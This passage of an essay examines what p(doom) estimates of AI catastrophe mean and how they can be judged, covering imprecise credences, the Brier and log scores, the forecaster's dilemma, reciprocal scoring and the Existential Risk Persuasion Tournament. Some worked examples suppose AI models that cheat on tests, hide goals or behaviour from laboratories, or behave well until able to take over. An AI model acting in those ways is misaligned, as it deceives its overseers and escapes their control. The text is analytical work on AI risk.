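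The word "my" suggests that the speaker is describing themselves, as in "my blood pressure is high". The sentence is then true if the speaker has that credence. The statistician Frank Lad, quoted in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser 2014), holds that such an answer can be correct or incorrect only in the sense of being honest or not. On this reading, Soares's figure of over 50% and the founder's figure of under 1% would both be true if honestly reported, and they would not contradict each other.

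Few listeners hear it that way, and the philosopher Seth Yalcin argues that they are right. In an AI version of his argument, "Suppose AI kills everyone by 2050 and I am confident that it won't" makes sense, because confident people are sometimes wrong, but "Suppose AI kills everyone by 2050 and it probably won't" does not. If "it probably won't" just meant "I am confident that it won't", both sentences should make sense. Yalcin thinks that talk of what is probable expresses a credence, much as a groan expresses pain without reporting it, and invites listeners to share that credence.

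On this account, people disagree when no single person could coherently hold all the credences they express. Soares and the founder disagree because the founder's figure covers the years to 2100, which include Soares's decade. Hubinger and Soares both spoke of the next ten years, but their statements are compatible because a credence of 60% satisfies both "more than 10%" and "more than 50%".

The philosopher Sarah Moss thinks that people can believe, assert and even know a probabilistic claim, as someone can know that a fair coin is 50% likely to land heads. If so, it makes sense to ask a person who says that catastrophe is 10% likely how they know, which it wouldn't if the number only expressed a feeling, as a groan does.

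A speaker may also be making a claim about what the evidence supports. In that case, two people who give different figures contradict each other only if they have the same evidence in mind. They can do so even if each honestly reports their own credence.

Journalists often report a personal estimate as a claim about the world. Hubinger wrote that he "personally" thought the risk was above 10%. The headline of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) omits that this was his own estimate, and the summary above the article attributes it to Anthropic's researchers in the plural.

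### The number as a badge

Some forecasts aren't attempts to predict anything. Harford retells a story about King Louis XI of France, who decided to execute his astrologer because he had foretold a lady's death so accurately. Louis first asked the astrologer when he himself would die, and the astrologer saved his own life by answering that he would die three days before the king. Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) figures is a good way to start serious conversations about AI.

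In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a high p(doom) has become a way for people in AI safety to signal identity and commitment. Some people who worry about AI make the same complaint. One argued in a LessWrong post, labelled as speculation, that worried people celebrate when someone in power uses the term, opponents reply with "doomer", and a question about risk turns into a contest between groups. If a number only signals loyalty to a group, two people who both say 40% are signalling the same loyalty, even if one means extinction and the other means disempowerment, and evidence about AI doesn't affect either person's number.

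The writer recommended plainer language for general audiences, such as "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". A reader objected that believing AI might kill everyone is a much stronger badge than the term p(doom). That seems right, and an honest credence can also help someone make friends. A better test of whether a stated number is an honest credence is whether the person would change it in response to evidence.

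Another LessWrong writer revived the argument in 2026, calling p(doom) a dumb meme. This writer wanted people to share the evidence that had changed their minds instead of their final figures. For example, a pessimist might start with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct, then learn of a promising alignment technique and move to 9 to 1. His p(doom) of 90% still sounds like bad news, but the evidence has cut his odds of extinction by a factor of 11. Someone who started at 10% and read the evidence the same way would now be at 1%.

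The host of a podcast that stages debates about AI doom replied that he would agree if everyone's figure were between 10% and 90%, because arguing about 30% versus 70% wastes a discussion. But more than a third of his guests either reject the question or give a figure such as 0.1%. He found a debate between Tegmark and Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, much clearer once Tegmark had given a figure over 90% and Ball one under 0.1%. He thinks the question yields only about one bit of information, but an important one.

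Comparing the odds supports him, since going from 0.1% to 10% multiplies them by 111, while going from 10% to 90% multiplies them by only 81. A comment under Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* adds that 2% and 17% call for very similar policies. Someone who would restrict AI if the risk were above 1% would do so at 2%, 10% or 17%, but not at 0.1%. So p(doom) can usefully sort people into a few broad groups, and for that purpose the difference between 12% and 15% hardly matters.

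### How officials read the number

Narayanan and Kapoor think that p(doom) estimates start as experts' vague fears and that officials can turn them back into vague impressions. Their example is Lina Khan, who called herself a techno-optimist and gave a p(doom) of 15%. If she meant extinction, that amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths among people now alive. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather experts dropped the numbers and spoke as bluntly as the Center for AI Safety did in its statement on AI risk, though they disagree with that statement.

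They republished the essay in 2026, with a new preface, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that forecasters don't intend to mislead, but ask officials to recognise that p(doom) figures don't come from a validated model, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast officials see.

Khan's remark shows that an official can misread a number, but it also supports asking for one. If she had only called herself a techno-optimist, nobody would have known that her optimism was compatible with a 15% risk of doom.

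### The weight of the evidence

You can't tell from a single number how much the speaker knows. Keynes wrote that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion but always adds to what he called its weight, giving us "a more substantial basis" for the conclusion. In the earlier example where models first cheated and later behaved better, the credence that alignment is hard ended where it had started, at 10%, but its weight had grown. New evidence may not always add weight, though. If researchers discovered that models can tell when they are being tested, they would know more but have less reason to rely on years of earlier tests.

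Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten post defending probabilities for one-off events, denies that a probability needs to convey how much evidence supports it. He gives 50% to heads on a fair coin, on a coin biased in an unknown direction, and on an unknown process whose results somebody has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. He also answers "no" both to whether vaccines cause autism and to whether drinking monkey blood does, although dozens of excellent studies support the first answer and the second rests only on nobody ever having suggested such a link. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

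That works in conversation, but a legislator who reads Hubinger's 10% in a newspaper usually can't ask him. Still, Alexander is right that one precise probability is compatible with very different amounts of knowledge, and the difference appears when new evidence arrives. Suppose a biased coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and you find these equally likely. Your credence in heads is 50%, the same as for a fair coin. After one toss lands heads, your credence for the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin, but for the biased one it is

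0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

A speaker can therefore convey weight by adding how far a particular discovery would move the number.

### Confidence as separate from probability

Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, study how intelligence analysts express uncertainty. They separate the probability of a claim from the analyst's confidence in that probability, and divide confidence into three parts:

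- **Reliability of the evidence:** how far the estimate rests on facts about the case instead of the analyst's prior assumptions.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how far apart the plausible estimates are.
- **Responsiveness:** how much the analyst expects the estimate to change with further study, given the time and resources available.

Their cases show why a high probability isn't always enough to justify action. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was of course part of a weapons programme, but that he could say so only with low confidence, because analysts hadn't found the other parts. Bush decided not to strike. The reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so waiting carried little risk. In 2011 President Obama had weaker evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and his advisers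 disagreed more. But they had no way left to learn more, and the occupants might leave, so he ordered the raid.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this framework and find that p(doom) forecasts do poorly on reliability and on the range of reasonable opinion. They don't discuss responsiveness, which matters most in deciding whether humanity should wait before building superintelligence. If five years of alignment research would probably move a 10% estimate to 2% or 40%, that is a strong reason to do the research first. If only building superintelligence would move it, waiting is less valuable. Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. He gave no probability, but his account of his uncertainty was informative.

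Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials can use such information. They gave 223 professionals at the US National War College three hypothetical decisions, including a hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the target building. They also varied the three parts of confidence, and each part affected some of the answers. Telling participants that further study could change the estimate made them more willing to delay, and this effect was twice as large as its effect on any other answer. The short scenarios lacked the pressures of a real decision, but the result suggests that experienced officials can use more than a single probability if somebody presents the information clearly.

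### Whether a belief can be a range

Obama's advisers gave probabilities from 30% to 95% that bin Laden was in Abbottabad. He complained that they were giving him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on about 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in their 2014 article that, for choosing between courses of action, a range is logically no different from a single figure. Someone who finds 40% and 80% equally plausible should act as if the probability were 60%, the average. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to give one number and explain separately how it might change.

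The argument assumes that you can say how plausible each end of the range is. Some philosophers think the evidence often doesn't allow even that. James Joyce wrote in 2005 that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". He represents a person's opinion by the set of credence functions that the evidence doesn't rule out. Each function assigns precise probabilities, and the person's opinion is whatever they all agree on. Someone with a p(doom) of 2–20% thinks catastrophe is more likely than drawing the one red ball from an urn of 100 and less likely than a coin landing heads, but has no view on whether it is more likely than one in ten. If they find evidence that is twice as likely given catastrophe as given no catastrophe, they update each function separately, and the range becomes about 4–33%.

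Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no perfectly rational person has such a range. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. Your probability that the next object is toothpaste might be a range such as 10–80%. You know in advance that you will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if it is toothpaste and loses $10 otherwise.

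| Credence in toothpaste | Expected gain from bet A | Expected gain from bet B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 |
| 45% | $3.75 | $1.25 |
| 80% | −$5.00 | $10.00 |

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Bet A is worth taking at any credence below 60% and bet B at any credence above 40%, so everyone with a precise credence takes at least one. But your committee disagrees about each bet, so it seems permissible to refuse either, and therefore both, which would give up the guaranteed $5.

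Elga considers several rules that could prevent this and rejects them all. One rule is to bet as though your credence were the midpoint of your range, 45%. You should then pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if the object is toothpaste, even though your evidence is too vague to justify an exact credence. Another rule is that refusing bet A narrows your range to 60–80%, but then you have changed your mind about the bag without learning anything about it. A third requires you to plan to take bet B after refusing bet A. Your earlier refusal then affects what you should do now, although the money at stake in bet B is the same as if nobody had offered you bet A.

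Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga hasn't established his conclusion. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, develops Moss's suggestion that people with imprecise credences must identify with a precise one when they act. He takes this to mean accepting a claim about probabilities, which needn't involve believing it. This reply is the most useful one for p(doom), because a government may have to use a single figure to calculate costs and benefits, and it can do so without claiming that the evidence supports exactly that figure.

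The dispute matters outside philosophy. A 2026 forum post that summarises Elga's paper under the same title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses it to dismiss an argument, based on imprecise probabilities, that nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer one action to another. If your range for the effect of a ban on AI includes both great benefit and great harm, you can't use it to decide whether to support one.

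Roger White objects that if a credence can be a range, learning something can predictably make your opinion vaguer. Suppose your credence that a laboratory's newest model has a hidden goal is 10–80%. A friend who knows the truth covers both faces of a fair coin, then writes the true answer, either "hidden goal" or "no hidden goal", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She tosses it and you see "hidden goal", so the coin landed heads if and only if the model has a hidden goal. The toss told you nothing about the model, so your credence in heads has to spread from exactly 50% to 10–80%. If you had seen the other label, it would have spread to 20–90%. Philosophers call this dilation, and you know before the toss that it will happen whichever side comes up.

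Joyce accepts the result, and it is less strange than it first seems because the label connects the coin to something you know very little about. Someone with a precise 30% credence in a hidden goal would also have to change their credence in heads, to 30% or 70%. But dilation means that a range isn't a simple measure of ignorance, since it can widen as you learn more.

### What a useful statement would include

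People who give a range rarely explain what it covers, though one sentence would be enough. "5–20%" could mean that the speaker's credence is imprecise, that people the speaker respects give figures in that range, or that the speaker has a single credence but expects further research to move it within that range. It could also mean that the speaker hasn't settled what counts as doom, which is partly why Aaronson gives 5–50%.

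The table sets Hubinger's statement from September 2026 beside an invented one that is more complete.

| | Hubinger | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills all humans | AI kills all humans |
| Date | Within the next decade | By the end of September 2036 |
| Conditions | None stated | Companies keep racing and no treaty limits them |
| Number | More than 10% | 12% |
| Range | Only a lower limit | 3–30%, where two more years of alignment research might move the number |
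| Reasons | Worry about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself | Superintelligence in time for this is 60% likely, and the risk if someone builds it is 20% |

The reasons behind an estimate matter most to a listener who disagrees with it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is only 20% likely by then, but accepts the 20% risk if it arrives, can replace one figure and get 4%. The same listener can't adjust Hubinger's "more than 10%" this way, because it isn't broken into separate figures.

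## Whether a single forecast can be right or wrong

Hubinger's estimate covers the period up to September 2036. If people are still here then, that alone won't show he was wrong, because something with a probability a little over 10% usually doesn't happen. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Any other p(doom) can still be faulty in at least five ways, and people who call a figure wrong rarely say which they mean.

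| Fault | What is wrong with the number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | It conflicts with the speaker's other credences. | 10% for AI killing everyone by 2036 and 5% for AI killing everyone by 2050 |
| Inaccurate | It is far from the truth value, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. | 90%, and no catastrophe comes |
| Uncalibrated | Events to which the speaker gives this probability happen more or less often than it implies. | A third of the things the speaker rates at 10% happen |
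| Unsupported | The speaker's evidence supports a different figure. | 90%, because of a dream |
| Different from the chance | The world has a different tendency to produce the event, if it has one at all. | 10%, when the chance is 40% |

A number can have one of these faults without the others. For the earlier coin, which lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time with nothing to indicate which, a 50% credence in heads is coherent and fits the evidence, but it is certain to differ from the chance. If the coin lands heads, someone who said 99% because of a horoscope was more accurate than someone who said 50%, despite having no good reason for saying 99%.

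Calibration needs a series of forecasts. With only one forecast, the event either happens or doesn't, so any figure between 0% and 100% would look uncalibrated. A forecaster can also be calibrated and know very little. If it rains on half the days in some town, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated. A colleague who says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest is also perfectly calibrated, provided that it rains on nine-tenths of the 90% days and one-tenth of the 10% days. The colleague's forecasts are more useful because they are more concentrated, a quality that Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call sharpness in *Forecaster's Dilemma*.

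### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number. It gives each forecast a penalty that depends on what happened, and forecasters compare their average penalties over many questions. The two best-known rules are:

- **The Brier score**, which is the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth value. A 10% forecast costs 0.1² = 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does.
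- **The log score**, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A 10% forecast costs −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, if the event doesn't happen and −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, if it does.

The forecaster who always says 50% has an average Brier score of 0.25, and the colleague has 0.09.

Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster expects the lowest penalty when she reports her actual credence. Suppose her credence in some event is 10%. The table shows the penalty she expects from different reports under these two rules and under a third, which uses the distance from the truth without squaring it.

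| What she reports | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | infinite | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.093 | 0.346 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.362 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

Honesty is best under the Brier and log scores. Under the plain distance she does best to say 0%, so that rule is improper. For the Brier score the general reason is short. If her credence is *p* and she reports *r*, she expects a penalty of

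*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on her report, and the squared term is smallest when *r* = *p*.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the log score inflates estimates of AI risk, because it gives an infinite penalty for saying 0% about something that happens. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster with only a rough range should report its higher end. Their footnote makes clear that the score doesn't quite reward this. If someone is 90% confident that the risk is 0.1% and 10% confident that it is 20%, the best report is the average, 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. That is about 20 times the median of 0.1%, which Narayanan and Kapoor think may be closer to what we mean by a "true belief". But by the law of total probability, the average is the person's credence in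 the catastrophe, so the score hasn't inflated it.

### Joyce's argument from accuracy

Scoring rules also give a reason for obeying the axioms of probability that doesn't involve money. In the earlier Dutch book example, a woman was 60% confident that someone would build superintelligence by 2035 and 50% confident that nobody would. Coherent credences of 55% and 45% would get a better total Brier score than hers whether or not anyone built it.

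| Credences (someone builds it, nobody does) | Total penalty if someone builds it | Total penalty if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 50% | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 55%, 45% | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth whatever happens, so she could improve her accuracy without learning anything about AI. In 1998 James Joyce generalised this into an argument for the probability axioms. For suitable measures of accuracy, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case, and no coherent set has such an alternative.

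The argument depends on the measure. With plain distance, her credences and the coherent pair have the same total penalty, 0.9 if someone builds superintelligence and 1.1 if nobody does, so she has no reason to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes several attempts to justify one measure over others. Two single out the Brier score, and most philosophers who use such arguments now assume some strictly proper rule, under which every dishonest report has a worse expected score than an honest one. A critic could reply that choosing such a measure builds in the preference for probabilities.

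Joyce's argument suits AI catastrophe better than the Dutch book argument does because it doesn't require anyone to settle a bet. If everyone died, a 5% credence in extinction would have been far from the truth, even with nobody left to measure how far. But like the Dutch book argument, Joyce's argument rules out only incoherent credences.

### How little one outcome shows

Suppose one forecaster gives AI catastrophe by 2036 a probability of 5%, another gives it 50%, and no catastrophe comes. As in the earlier comparison of 10% and 50%, survival is weak evidence for the lower figure. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, so someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be the right one should now be about 66% confident in the lower one. The first forecaster's Brier penalty is a hundred times smaller, 0.0025 against 0.25, which can make the evidence look much stronger than it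 is.

The log score is harder to misread. The difference between the two penalties, 0.05 and 0.69, is the natural logarithm of 1.9, so it measures exactly how far the outcome favours one forecaster over the other. The ratio of two Brier scores does not measure this.

If both gave the same figures for each of five successive decades, and humanity survived them all, the likelihood ratio would reach 1.9⁵, or about 25. But few forecasters would keep the same figure for 50 years. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 different questions to reliably distinguish accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Waiting does help with slow-moving subjects that recur. *Long range subjective probability* uses questions about national borders and nuclear weapons that Tetlock's project posed in 1988 and 1997 and researchers could not fully score until 2022. There is no comparable list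 of past questions about superintelligence.

People judge advisers by single outcomes anyway. Lerch and colleagues quote a Latin epigram that John Owen published in 1607, in which Ancus is thought wise because his foolish advice happened to turn out well, while even Cato would look foolish if a prudent plan failed.

### When only survivors can keep score

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if someone applies it whatever happens. After human extinction nobody can, so a forecaster pays a penalty only if humanity survives. Someone with credence *p* in extinction who reports *r* then expects a Brier penalty of

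(1 − *p*) × *r*².

If a forecast of extinction can be scored only when extinction doesn't happen, a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *r* has an expected Brier penalty of (1 − *p*) × *r*². For any *p* below 1, this is smallest when *r* = 0, so the score no longer rewards honest reporting and is not proper. A forecaster who is 50% confident of extinction expects a penalty of 0.125 if she says so and none if she says 0%. The log score has the same defect, since its expected penalty becomes −(1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *r*), which is also smallest when *r* = 0.

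Lerch and colleagues present a general result that covers this case. If someone multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is the forecaster's honest probabilities multiplied by those weights and then rescaled to add up to 1. With a weight of 1 for survival and 0 for extinction, honest credences of 50% and 50% turn into a report of 100% survival. A permanent loss of human control is less extreme, because people might still be around. Suppose the woman is 50% confident that humanity will lose control, and thinks there is only a one in ten chance that anyone would still be checking forecasts afterwards. Her best report is

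0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%.

When people evaluate forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the "forecaster's dilemma". In their simulation, one forecaster makes the best possible predictions and another deliberately adds 2.5 to each of them. Over all 10,000 cases, the exaggerator's mean squared error is about ten times as large, 6.96 against 0.67. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator's error is smaller, 1.61 against 2.12. They also cite the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and the scientists won their case in the Supreme Court only in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the probability stated, never by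 what happened, and then checking how often the events in each group occurred.

Both distortions could affect how AI forecasts are judged. If an AI system caused a disaster that killed a million people, reporters would look up who had given a high p(doom), and the people with the highest figures would look wisest. If AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to compare the forecasts. A crude rule that predicts no change gives AI catastrophe a probability of 0% every year, and it will have the best record on that question until a catastrophe happens.

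An organiser could restore the reward for honesty by paying in advance. Suppose a forecaster who reports *r* receives $100 × *r* now and owes −$100 × ln(1 − *r*) if humanity survives. Someone who reports 10% receives $10 and may later owe $10.54, and someone who reports 50% receives $50 and may later owe $69.31. Ignoring interest, the expected gain is

$100 × (*r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*)),

which is greatest when *r* = *p*. This is really Caplan's loan to Yudkowsky with the terms tied to the stated probability, so it has the same problems with interest, repayment and cheaper sources of money.

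The people who now give low figures may still be honest, since someone who doesn't care about the score loses nothing by saying what they think.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

A good track record on ordinary questions may not be a reason to trust someone's figure for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it wouldn't expose a forecaster who grossly overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and suppose that these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They say we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F's average score will be better than G's with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

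G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. G's reports differ from the truth on only a fraction ε of the questions. On those, the floor adds roughly ε to the expected log penalty and ε² to the expected Brier penalty, so the average gap over all questions is about ε² for the log score and ε³ for the Brier score. Luck gives each forecaster's score on a single question a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). Detecting the gap therefore takes around 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ questions with the log score and 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² with the Brier score.

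These figures assume that F and G answer different questions, so that each has separate luck even on the 99% of questions where they follow the same policy. If both answer the same questions, their scores on that 99% are identical and the luck cancels out. Our own calculation for this case, which is not in the essay, gives about 100,000 forecasts for either score. For the Brier score it goes as follows:

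1. Take G's penalty minus F's on each question. This difference is 0 unless the event's true probability *p* is below ε.
2. When *p* is below ε, the expected difference is (ε − *p*)². Averaged over all questions, it is ε³/3.
3. The difference varies mainly because a few of the unlikely events happen. G gave them a higher probability, so G then beats F by about 2(ε − *p*). The variance this causes is about ε⁴/3 per question.
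4. After N questions, F's expected lead is Nε³/3, with a standard deviation of √(Nε⁴/3). F is ahead with a probability of 95% when the lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which requires N = 8.1/ε², or about 81,000.

With the log score, the average difference and its variance are both about ε²/4, so the same reasoning gives N = 10.8/ε², or about 108,000. Both estimates are roughly 10/ε². They are rough because the calculation treats luck as normally distributed, although only about five of the unlikely events would happen in 100,000 questions.

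Only about 1,000 of those 100,000 questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest don't help detect G's habit. A contest that asked only about events that unlikely could therefore detect it with about 1,000 questions, or fewer if G's errors were very large. For example, suppose G gives 1% to 300 unrelated events that each have a one in a million chance. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that such overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong.

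Their other objection still holds. The 300 unlikely events would have to be things like dam failures and bank collapses, and someone who can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk for dams may not be able to do so for superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections wouldn't persuade anyone to take the announcement seriously.

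### Scoring forecasters against one another

If the outcome won't be known in time, a forecast might be scored against other people's forecasts instead. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide people with good track records into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other group. The closer the prediction, the larger the prize. An organiser can pay at once, so scoring doesn't depend on anyone surviving a catastrophe.

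People who are rewarded for agreeing may coordinate on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They would answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search and 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these answers is stable, because if everyone gives it, nobody gains by switching. But if Anna always does the serious modelling, the others know that somebody does, and everyone expects serious modelling to lead to the same answer, then only 500 million is stable.

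The experiments support reciprocal scoring for ordinary questions. In the first, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule, on questions whose answers researchers could check. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a control group that had no reward for accuracy. In the second, skilled forecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Karger and colleagues say the resulting ranking of the policies holds up well in hindsight.

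They admit that the method can go wrong. A forecaster has a reason to ignore private information that the other group won't have. They propose using large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster may also expect the other group to be biased. Someone who thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is 20%, but expects the other group's median to be 3%, does best by predicting 3%.

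Karger and colleagues think that people with strong track records have little reason to expect such bias in one another. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this defence works for AI extinction, because it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Effort may not help when there is little evidence to find, and forecasters can easily guess that others will stay near the published medians of an earlier tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right. Reciprocal scores measure how well someone understands informed opinion, which is a good substitute for the truth only where that opinion is based on evidence.

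### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor examined the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who were experts and superforecasters, answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some answers could be checked within two years and others only in 2100. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, bonuses went to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say. The bonuses didn't depend on the accuracy of a participant's own p(doom), which was therefore scored only indirectly.

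| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (at least a tenth of humanity dies) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The tournament counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. The AI row gives the median of the AI experts, and the other two rows cover experts in all subjects.

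Participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If this skill indicates good judgement, the result counts against the high figures. But superforecasters were better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, not at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have done better because they already knew each other's views.

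The organisers' peer-reviewed paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), raises a different doubt about the high figures. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of embarrassment. That may be true, but someone who expects AI to behave well until it is powerful enough to take over would also have good reason to agree with the sceptics about the next few years and disagree about 2100.

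The wording of a question can change the answers more than either effect. In a separate survey of the public, asking about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. In a personal comment on the announcement, an employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody had tested this, so part of the 3% could still be due to the percentage format.

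### What the resolved questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares each participant's accuracy on these short-range questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that forecasting skill has no bearing on estimates of long-term risk, because the test had little chance of detecting a link. It included only 38 questions, and separating skill from luck takes about a hundred. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual participants did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term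 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, though both were far more accurate than members of the public.

The results are clearer for the four questions about AI. Three were about how well language models would do on the standard tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY by 2024 or 2025. The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025.

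| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Each of the four outcomes alone favours the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4. Multiplying these ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be the combined ratio only if the outcomes were independent. All four reflect the same rapid improvement in AI models, so the true ratio is probably closer to that of a single outcome. This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more on how soon very powerful AI will arrive, but not on whether people could control it.

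The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

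## Why stated probabilities drift, and when drift is a fault

A p(doom) can change many times before anyone learns the outcome, even if the reasoning behind it is sound, though critics often treat the changes as a sign of bad reasoning. A rise from 3% to 17% in a year, for example, makes the first number look careless or the second look like panic. Probability theory allows large changes, and even changes in a direction that anyone could have predicted, but it limits what the possible changes can average to and how likely large ones can be.

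### Today's credence is an average of later ones

Let H be the claim that AI catastrophe will happen, and E some piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. By the law of total probability,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E).

The two conditional probabilities are the credences a person would hold after learning whether E is true, each weighted by the probability of that result. Today's credence must therefore equal the weighted average of the possible later credences. Yudkowsky (2007) named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

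In an earlier example, someone with a 22% credence in takeover thought a laboratory was twice as likely to catch a model hiding its behaviour if a takeover was coming. Suppose the probability of a catch is 40% if a takeover is coming and 20% if not. The overall chance of a catch is then 24.4%, and a catch would raise the credence to 36%. Catching nothing would lower it to 17.5%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average is still 22%.

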